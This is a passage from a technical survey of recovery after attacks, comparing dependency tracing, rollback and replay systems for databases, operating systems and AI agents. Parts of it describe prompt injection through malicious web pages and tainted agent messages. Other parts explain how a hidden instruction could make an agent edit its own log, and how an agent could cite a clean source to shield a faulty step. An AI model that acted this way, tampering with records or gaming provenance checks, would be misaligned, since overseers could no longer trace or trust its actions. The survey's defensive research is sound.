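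In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, AgentTracer found 94% of the injection points, the next best tool found 76%, and NeuroTaint found 40%. Yao and colleagues had to rebuild some of the rival tools from published descriptions, which may have put them at a disadvantage. When the researchers linked calls by order in time instead of using the recorded reasoning, accuracy fell from 91% to 74% and the share of attack calls recovered fell from 90% to 59%.

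Missing a tenth of the attacker's calls is a lot for recovery, because the call involving the login key may be among them. AgentTracer also keeps only the path that leads to the suspicious call, so finding damage on other branches requires a forward pass, like the one that found the `helper` backdoor on the firm's server. AgentTracer looks only for injected instructions, so it would not explain why an agent mistakenly priced the lamp at 4.

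### Repairing a faulty memory

Many agents save notes in a memory that they can use in later sessions. A wrong note can lead to a wrong answer, which the agent may then save as another note. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes dependency-guided rollback repair, which starts once someone has identified the faulty memory.

The method uses a dependency graph of user messages, memories and the agent's steps, which include reading or changing a memory, making a claim, planning, calling a tool, receiving its result and answering. Some links record, for example, that a claim cited a memory or that one memory came from another. Other links record the order of the steps, but taint does not spread along them, because order alone doesn't show that one step affected another. The method therefore avoids marking all 38 steps.

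The repair has four stages:

1. **Trace.** It finds the step that wrote the faulty memory, or that should have deleted or updated it, and marks everything that depends on it. If there is no such step, it starts from the memory itself.
2. **Check for other support.** It keeps a marked claim, plan, answer or memory change that also has a clean source. If S is the set of sources the step cites, F the faulty memories, A everything marked and U the user's messages, the repair keeps the step when S − (F ∪ A ∪ U) ≠ ∅.
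3. **Clean up.** It deletes the faulty memories and discards the output of unsupported steps. It sets aside an unsupported memory derived from a faulty one only if it still contains a telltale detail, such as the wrong number.
4. **Re-run.** It repeats the discarded steps that could affect the final answer, in their original order, and always produces a new final answer.

In one test, a customer-support agent had a correct note that customers could get a refund within 30 days. A faulty update changed the period to 45 days, and the agent passed on the wrong figure. The trace marked 21 items. The repair deleted the wrong note and re-ran the update and the steps behind the final answer, which produced the correct answer of 30 days. It kept four other marked memories because they had independent support.

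Another agent had a memory that overstated one shop's price, so it recommended a more expensive shop. Deleting the memory did not correct the recommendation. The repair also had to repeat the price comparison, and none of the alternative methods did this.

The main benchmark has 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support. The researchers planted four kinds of fault: false values, out-of-date memories, memories belonging to another user, and inaccurate summaries. A case counts as recovered if the new answer has all the expected facts and none of the false ones. To measure recurrence, they loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the last question again.

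| Method | Recovery | Recurrence among recovered cases | Legitimate memories kept | Model calls per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 0% | – | 100% | 0 |
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 0% | 4.0 |
| Delete memories used by affected steps | 34.0% | 43.1% | 78.9% | 4.1 |
| Audit the memory for suspect records | 32.0% | 29.2% | 98.0% | 10.4 |
| Trace and re-run, leaving the memory alone | 60.7% | 34.1% | 99.7% | 4.7 |
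| Have a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 100% | 9.8 |
| Dependency-guided repair | 85.3% | 26.6% | 100% | 5.7 |

Dependency-guided repair corrected the most answers, but over a quarter of those corrections did not last. For out-of-date memories, the recurrence rate was 78.1%. One likely reason is that the failed update also left the correct new memory missing, and deleting the old one does not add it. Re-running about three-quarters of the original steps, instead of an eighth, cut overall recurrence to 7.1% but took 24 model calls per case.

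Dependency-guided repair's lead in recovery also depends on the model. These results are for GPT-4o, but with Gemini-3.6-Flash, repair planned by a language model did slightly better, at 74.0% against 73.3%. On 50 harder cases adapted from another benchmark, most with several faulty memories, dependency-guided repair recovered 68% and the next best method 54%.

The benchmark provides little evidence of how well the method cleans up memories derived from a faulty one. Of 143 such memories, the support check kept 141, and the repair set none aside. The check is lenient because one clean source is enough, even if it supports only part of a step. For example, a plan that specifies a destination and a budget passes if its clean source mentions only the destination.

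The method also needs complete records. The researchers' agent has to cite the memories and results it uses, and those citations become links in the graph. In the supplier example, the method would miss the four affected steps without citations unless another recorded link led to them. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes more generally that a rollback covers only the known descendants of a bad memory, so an undiscovered summary or learned skill may still contain it.

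ChronoMem (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) saves a snapshot of the whole memory at every write and needs no such graph. The user can ask in ordinary language for an earlier snapshot. Like any full rollback, restoring one also removes the legitimate memories added since.

Either kind of recovery is rare. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, classified 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information and 27 offered any rollback. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption, or what resources it took. The 27 include systems that restore a stored fact, compensate for a half-finished task or reverse an outside effect such as a payment, so fewer than 27 can reverse an outside effect. The survey is not a complete census, but it probably does not understate the share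 of work that offers rollback, because its searches deliberately looked for such work.

### Running the model again

Retro repeats an action only if the repair has changed its inputs. That check saves little work for an agent that keeps everything in its context. Removing the malicious page changes the input to every later model call, so all 38 steps would have to run again, including the 29 that the page did not affect.

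A different answer the second time would not prove that the page had mattered, because models also vary for unrelated reasons. In *Repair or Resample*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs by teams of agents on web tasks and repeated each one three times, with the model's temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. Re-running legitimate work can therefore damage correct results.

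Their tool, SymTrace, limits this variation by recording every exchange with the model and the tools. To replay a run, it restarts the agent software and supplies the recorded outputs instead of calling the model. It checks that each request matches the original in content and position, and stops at the first mismatch. At a chosen step, it switches to live calls so that a repair can take effect.

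Luan and colleagues tested SymTrace on 536 failed runs. Rerunning from the beginning reproduced the original failure in 67.97% of attempts, while replaying the steps before the failure and running the rest live reproduced it in 80.78%. In 71% of cases, the failure came so early that SymTrace could reuse only two or three steps. Its advantage over a full rerun rose to about 26 percentage points when it could reuse at least nine.

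The live part of a replay remained unpredictable. In one case, three replays that began identically produced three different unsupported answers. In another, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the repeated one.

A correct final answer does not prove that the repair worked. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run and all three repair methods lacked the necessary data, but one full rerun gave the accepted answer, 30%, from general knowledge of the weather.

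For the supplier comparison, recorded outputs would reproduce steps 1 to 11 exactly. With the page removed, strict matching would stop at step 13 because the model's context would have changed. The model would then have to run live, and no recording can show what it would have done without the page. Several live runs would at least show how much its answers normally vary, as the repeated login sessions did for Shafique and colleagues.

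Live steps can also repeat the original problem. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026) distinguish a one-off slip, which a second attempt may avoid, from a cause that remains. If the malicious page is still online, the agent may read it again, so someone has to block the page or warn the agent. Their recovery program does not try to reverse changes the agent made outside its own context, and refers them to a person.

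Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) note in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that a model may word a repeated payment request differently, so a check for duplicates may miss it and the firm could pay twice. They also had a language model analyse 95 failed agent runs. By the model's assessment, restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 runs, while in 56 the fault lay in a plan or rule that the restored agent would follow again.

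### Starting again from a clean context

If the malicious text stays in an agent's context, its second attempt is likely to go wrong in the same way. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication*, using one agent that plans a program and another that writes it. An attacker adds an unauthorised instruction to the planner's message, such as one to send the program's results elsewhere. A checker outside the models rejects any program that would do something the user's task does not allow, and the second agent tries again.

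The method marks as tainted the rejected program, the message and anything the system has recorded as coming from them. It then extracts the factual claims from the message and keeps those that a trusted store of information confirms. The new context contains the user's task, the rules, the confirmed facts and a short reason for the rejection. Because nothing else enters the new context, the method doesn't have to find every tainted item, and an unrecorded dependency cannot bring the attacker's text back in.

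The table shows how often one model, Qwen3.5-9B, produced a working program with no unauthorised effects. In the last column, the message contained a detail that the second agent needed and could not get from the task.

| Second attempt | Message not needed | Message needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the message and the rejected program | 0.6% | not reported |
| Remove the whole message | 84.2% | 18.5% |
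| Keep only confirmed facts | 82.9% | 63.0% |

With the study's three models, retrying in the contaminated context succeeded 0% to 8.5% of the time. Keeping confirmed facts always had a higher success rate than removing a message that the agent needed, though in one setup the rates were close, at 30.5% and 28.5%. The models were small, and the trusted store always held the missing detail. The method would have discarded that detail if it had appeared only in the attacked message.

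The firm could build a clean context for its agent from the original request, its own price records and the suppliers' quotes. Northgate would be back in the comparison. The correct postage rates from the malicious page would be missing unless another source confirmed them. The agent would also need a list of the actions it had already taken, such as requesting quotes, so that it did not repeat them.

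### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent may have permission to edit the files that hold its notes and history, just as it may be able to delete backups. The attack in AgentTracer's example ended by clearing the agent's working memory, and a hidden instruction could also lead an agent to edit its log. The harness therefore has to send the action history somewhere the agent cannot write, such as storage that protects old versions.

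A protected log preserves the agent's explanations, but they may still be false. Yao and colleagues accept that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision, so AgentTracer ties that reasoning to calls the agent actually made. This confirms that the calls happened, but not why the agent made them.

Citations have the same weakness. In the repair method of Wang, Yu and colleagues, a marked step can be kept if it has one clean source, so an agent that cited the firm's own price list alongside the malicious page could keep its faulty comparison. A misbehaving agent might do this deliberately. El Hamraoui and colleagues warn that content which diverted the agent may also divert a model used to investigate the problem. A test like NeuroTaint's replaces the page with neutral text and runs the step again. This measures the page's influence without relying on the agent's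 explanation, but it takes several runs to tell a real effect from the model's normal variation.

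## How the systems compare on cost, false dependencies and conflicts

The table compares nine of the systems. The costs are for normal running, before any repair.

| System | What it records | How it finds the damage | Repair | What must be trustworthy | Cost | Work left for people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | dependencies between database transactions | follows those dependencies | removes | the database and its log | under 8% fewer transactions a second | identify the attack, enter lost transactions again |
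| S4 | every version of every file | a person searches the versions and audit log | restores old versions | the storage device | under 13%, plus space for all changed data | choose versions, redo later edits |
| Brown and Patterson's e-mail server | mail requests and disk snapshots | doesn't trace it | rewinds everything, re-runs all requests | the proxy and storage server | 62 to 484 ms a session, 0.45 GB a day per 1,000 users | fix the cause, redo changes made outside the mail interface |
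| Taser | system calls | spreads taint among processes, files and connections | removes | the kernel | 0.6% to 7.4%, 1.9 to 11 GB a day | choose a policy and files to ignore, settle conflicts |
| Retro | system calls and their results | compares inputs before and after the repair | re-runs | the kernel | 35% to 127% on one core, 2% to 33% with a spare core, 4 to 150 GB a day | answer questions about network sessions |
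| Warp | web requests, queries, browser actions | runs old requests on patched code | re-runs | the server software | 24% to 27%, 2 to 3.2 GB a day | supply the patch, settle conflicts at login |
| Sanare | requests, database and file changes, outside calls | matches changes to requests with a neural network | restores old versions, compensates | the proxies | 12% to 17%, 17 to 29 GB per million requests | identify the malicious request, check the matches |
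| Aire | requests between services | re-runs, then sends corrections to other services | re-runs | each service's software | 19% to 30%, 8 to 12 GB a day | deal with services that refuse a repair |
| Planarian | an AI agent's sandbox and database changes | doesn't trace it | reverses everything since a checkpoint | the proxy | 3% | redo good changes made after the checkpoint |

The percentages can't be used to rank the systems, partly because they measure different things. Retro's 127% is the extra time its web server needed per request. Warp's designers measured overhead as lost throughput, and by that measure Retro's result is 56%. Retro's 35% for HotCRP becomes 26%, about the same as Warp's loss on MediaWiki.

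The slowdown also depends on the hardware. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested a program that tracks the processes and files an AI agent affects. On the same workload, one version slowed a fast desktop computer by 0.2% and a slower machine by 3.5%. Some designs also move overhead elsewhere. Taser, for example, sends its logs to a second machine. Log sizes are easier to compare than slowdowns, but a gigabyte a day was a much larger burden in 2003 than it is now.

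### Coarse and detailed records

A coarse record takes little storage, but it creates false dependencies, which link events that had no real connection. In *Trading Elephants for Ants*, Le, Wang and colleagues ran each application in its own container, an isolated part of the computer, and recorded only what passed between containers. In a trial with five students, the raw logs took up 13.1 GB, while the record needed for recovery took up 12 MB. However, after a container reads one malicious file, everything it writes counts as tainted. If a student opened a malicious document in a word processor and then wrote an essay in the same session, recovery would discard the new work on the essay. Starting each application in a fresh container limits the loss to one session.

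A detailed record avoids many of these errors but takes more space and often requires knowledge of the application. For example, Retro can skip re-running a login because it has a manager written for account lookups, and Warp needed annotations for MediaWiki's tables.

*Eureka* (2026), which concerns AI agents for scientific research, recommends recording too many dependencies rather than too few when the exact ones are unknown. It argues that an extra link causes unnecessary recomputation, but a missing one can leave an invalid conclusion in use. That is good advice for a system that re-runs work, such as Retro, but in a system that removes work, such as Taser, each extra link could make it remove legitimate work.

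### Dependency explosion

Long-running programs cause many of the false dependencies. A browser may load hundreds of pages before it saves a malicious file, and a log of system calls doesn't show which page the file came from, so tracing tools link the file to every page. Researchers call this dependency explosion, and *A Benign Activity Extraction Method for Malignant Activity Identification using Data Provenance* (2025) still describes it as a major problem, with graphs of over a million links.

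Lee, Zhang and Xu, in *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (2013), propose a remedy for false dependencies called BEEP. Long-running programs, including all 94 they examined, spend most of their time in a loop, handling one request, e-mail or mouse click on each pass. BEEP treats each pass as a separate unit, so an output depends only on the inputs to its own unit and to any units that passed data to it.

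In one test, a user visited 11 websites and received 14 e-mails in 29 minutes. One e-mail contained a link to a backdoor, which the user downloaded and ran. The researchers then traced the backdoor to its source in three ways:

| Method | Processes | Files | Connections | Links |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary system call log | 51 | 15 | 251 | 354 |
| Taser's dependency intervals | 50 | 14 | 39 | 145 |
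| BEEP | 10 | 2 | 6 | 23 |

BEEP's graph led to the right e-mail. Taser's intervals removed many false links but also a real one, because the browser loaded the page in one thread (a strand of work inside a program) and saved the file in another. Taser's trace therefore never reached the e-mail.

BEEP also helps with the forward pass, which King and Chen thought was harder. In another test, an intruder edited the file that stores a user's past commands. Every later shell read that file, so tracing through the ordinary log marked 348 processes and 512 files as affected, while BEEP marked four processes and one file.

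BEEP slowed programs by less than 1.4% and made logs 12% larger on average, in addition to the overhead of the ordinary system call log. Before using it, someone must run each program through typical tasks so that BEEP can find its loops, and then install an altered copy of the program. If those trial runs miss a way that units exchange data, BEEP may lose a real dependency. A later method, *MPI*, avoids the trial runs by annotating the tasks in each program, and has lower overhead than BEEP.

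### Following data inside programs

A more precise method follows individual bytes as a program copies and changes them. This is far too slow for a computer that people are using. Bacs, Vermeulen and colleagues, in *System-level Support for Intrusion Recovery* (2012), therefore moved the work to a second machine in their system, DiskDuster:

1. The working computer records what is needed to repeat its execution exactly.
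2. A separate server replays the recording and tracks taint byte by byte.
3. After an alarm, DiskDuster finds the moment of infection and marks everything the malicious program wrote.
4. If a legitimate program read any of that data, DiskDuster marks its later output as suspicious, even if no malicious bytes reached it.
5. It restores the disk to its state before the infection, removes the malicious data and lists the suspicious files for a person to check.

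The tracking made the replay about 20 times slower. The researchers still expect the server to keep up, because a replay doesn't have to wait for users or the network. They put the overhead of recording at a few percent, based on earlier work rather than their own measurements.

Researchers tested DiskDuster with real malware during three days of a researcher's ordinary work. After a Sality virus infection, it left 16 suspicious files to check outside temporary folders, one of them the user's own. After a Zhelatin worm infection, it left 54, four of them the user's own. Checking four personal files takes little work, but the researchers tested only a single-user Windows computer.

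DiskDuster records from outside the operating system, so unlike Taser and Retro, it can repair an attack on the kernel. But if any part of a file is malicious, DiskDuster restores the whole file, which may discard legitimate edits. Like a database log, it also misses any influence that passes through a person, such as when someone reads tampered data and acts on it.

Arnold, described in *Eidetic Systems* (Devecsery, Chow and colleagues, 2014), postpones detailed tracking until somebody asks a question. It records the inputs that a program could not reproduce, such as network data, the time, and the order of certain events. It can then use these inputs to rerun any recorded program exactly and examine how data moved through it.

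Four of the researchers used Arnold on their own workstations for 16 to 25 days. It stored 0.8 to 2.6 GB a day, so they estimated that a 4 TB drive would last 4 to 14 years. Even the lower estimate is about 12 times Mandiant's median for espionage. With a separate disk for the logs, Arnold slowed all but one of the tested tasks by less than 8%, and downloading a large collection of program code took 15% longer. When the logs shared the main disk, that download took about twice as long as normal.

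In one test, a user had put a wrong citation into a bibliography file shared by several papers. Arnold took 111 seconds to find the papers that contained the citation and an e-mail used to send one of them. It correctly left out papers that used the same file but not that citation. The small firm needs the same distinction between Alice's and Bob's invoices.

Arnold can also compare what a user typed with what was on the screen, which may reveal some dependencies that pass through a person. It would detect a copied phrase, but probably not the link between the 150 the clerk saw and the 70 the clerk typed. Devecsery and colleagues treat this matching as the weakest evidence because it can miss real dependencies and report false ones.

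Arnold traces damage but doesn't repair it. Its log contains enough information to recreate everything the user did, including private browsing, so an intruder who obtained it would learn far more than from the current files.

### Recording on current systems

Recent tools can record system calls with fairly little overhead, but many lose entries under heavy load. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, tested five open-source tools with bursts of 50,000 connections, file writes or program starts. They knew how many events to expect, so they could count the missing ones.

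The eAudit tool lost no events and added 5.9% to processor time in the network test and 12% in the file test. It saves a plain list of events, and the graph is built later. The four tools that build a graph while recording lost 90% to 100% of the events in most tests. One of them, CamFlow, had the highest overhead of all, 55% in the network test, and still lost about 95% of the events.

An overhead figure therefore means little without the rate of lost entries. If the entry for the intruder's change to `prices` is missing, a recovery system can neither trace nor undo that change. Ordinary servers are rarely as busy as the ones in these tests, but an intruder could deliberately create a burst of activity.

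Houssel and colleagues also describe a way to falsify log entries. A program gives the kernel a file's name by passing a pointer to the program's own memory. If the recorder reads the name before the kernel does, the program can change it in between, and the log will name the wrong file. In the Linux version they examined, 69% of system calls took at least one such pointer. Recording later, when the kernel has made its own copy and checks permissions, gives better protection.

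Agent-Warden has low overhead partly because it records less. It marks the files that an agent's processes write and any program that later reads them. In the researchers' test, it followed a file from an agent to an unrelated script, a connection missing from the log of the agent's software. But when a process ends, Agent-Warden also marks the process that started it, even if no data passed between them, and Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause false positives. The marks disappear when the machine restarts. Agent-Warden also doesn't keep old file contents, so it could help find an agent's damage but not repair it.

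### Four kinds of replay conflict

Better records reduce false dependencies, but a system that tries to keep or repeat legitimate work can still run into four kinds of replay conflict.

| Conflict | Example | Remedies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The object no longer exists | Alice added a paragraph to a wiki page that the attacker had created | Taser keeps the object under a marked name, the e-mail server creates a replacement folder, and Warp asks the user |
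| Someone has already seen the result | A customer has an invoice with the wrong total | Retro and the e-mail server send explanations, Aire sends corrections to other services, and Cordon holds messages until after a check |
| The session cannot be repeated | A login needs the user's own computer and new encryption keys | Retro repeats only the account lookup or asks for help, Dare re-runs both machines together, and Warp repeats the user's clicks in a copy of the browser |
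| The program behaves differently by chance | Re-creating an account gives it another number | Retro tries the original number first, Warp and Shuttle supply the original time and random values, and SymTrace supplies a model's recorded answers |

The conflicts a system encounters depend on what it records. Retro controlled only one end of each connection, so it needed help with network sessions. Warp also recorded the browser and could replay most of these sessions.

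Replaying recorded values handles nondeterminism only while the program makes the same calls as in the original run. An AI agent soon starts making different calls once a repair has changed its context.

When someone has already acted on a wrong result, the e-mail server's cautious handling of deletions is safer than Warp's rule of repeating any click on an unchanged button. A compromise would be to repeat actions that are easy to reverse and ask before deleting anything or paying anyone.

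### What organisations use in practice

Le and colleagues wrote that the standard response to a break-in was to reinstall the machine and restore a backup. For databases, the usual tool is still point-in-time recovery. An administrator can lose fewer later transactions by restoring the old copy beside the live database and copying selected rows across, but has to work out by hand which rows to copy.

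Version control is the main exception. Git's `revert` command cancels one past change, keeps the later ones, and reports a conflict if a later change affected the same lines. This works because programmers save their changes in small, separate steps. But Git doesn't trace dependencies between files, so reverting a change can break a program that now relies on it.

Several companies now sell recovery tools for AI agents. In *When AI Agents Go Awry* (2025), Rubrik announced Agent Rewind, a tool for understanding and undoing agents' unwanted actions. According to Virtualization Review's *Rubrik Hits Undo on AI Agent Mistakes* (2025), Agent Rewind links each action to the prompt and plan behind it, and can rewind changes to files, databases, configurations and code repositories. Kovar (2026) reports in *Commvault Unveils Recovery Studio, Expands AgentRecover For AI Recovery* that Commvault expanded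 its AgentRecover product in November 2026.

In December 2026, HYCU, another supplier of backup software, acknowledged the problem from the lamp example. Its *AI Resilience Part 5* warns that restoring an old record may erase a person's later update, while correcting only that record may leave the mistake's effects in other systems.

These are vendors' own descriptions, or reports based on them. A buyer could learn more from a simple trial like the one in EvoUndo's evaluation, in which an agent changes one field of a record, a person changes another field, and the product has to undo only the agent's change.

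### Why selective repair is still rare

The evidence on this question comes from tests and from designers' comments, not from organisations that considered selective repair and rejected it.

The best-supported explanation is that the systems are hard to install and maintain. Of the eight research systems for building dependency graphs that Houssel and colleagues surveyed, only one was still maintained, and two needed a modified Linux kernel. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes similar obstacles with existing tools for recording and replaying programs, which required people to record an entire virtual machine, modify the kernel or compiler, or add recording code throughout their programs. Warp doesn't change the kernel but needs an extension in every user's browser.

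The overhead of recording is well documented, and Retro's would deter many owners of busy servers. But overhead can't fully explain why ordinary databases still don't offer this kind of repair, because Phoenix and TRACE had little effect on normal database performance.

Kim blamed Retro's aggressive changes to a live machine, but that is one designer's judgement.

Two other explanations are plausible but lack direct evidence. Recording adds overhead every day, but an organisation may never need the repair, so it may prefer to risk losing a few days' work. After a break-in, administrators may also trust a freshly installed machine more than a repaired one, because a single missed backdoor would let the intruder return.
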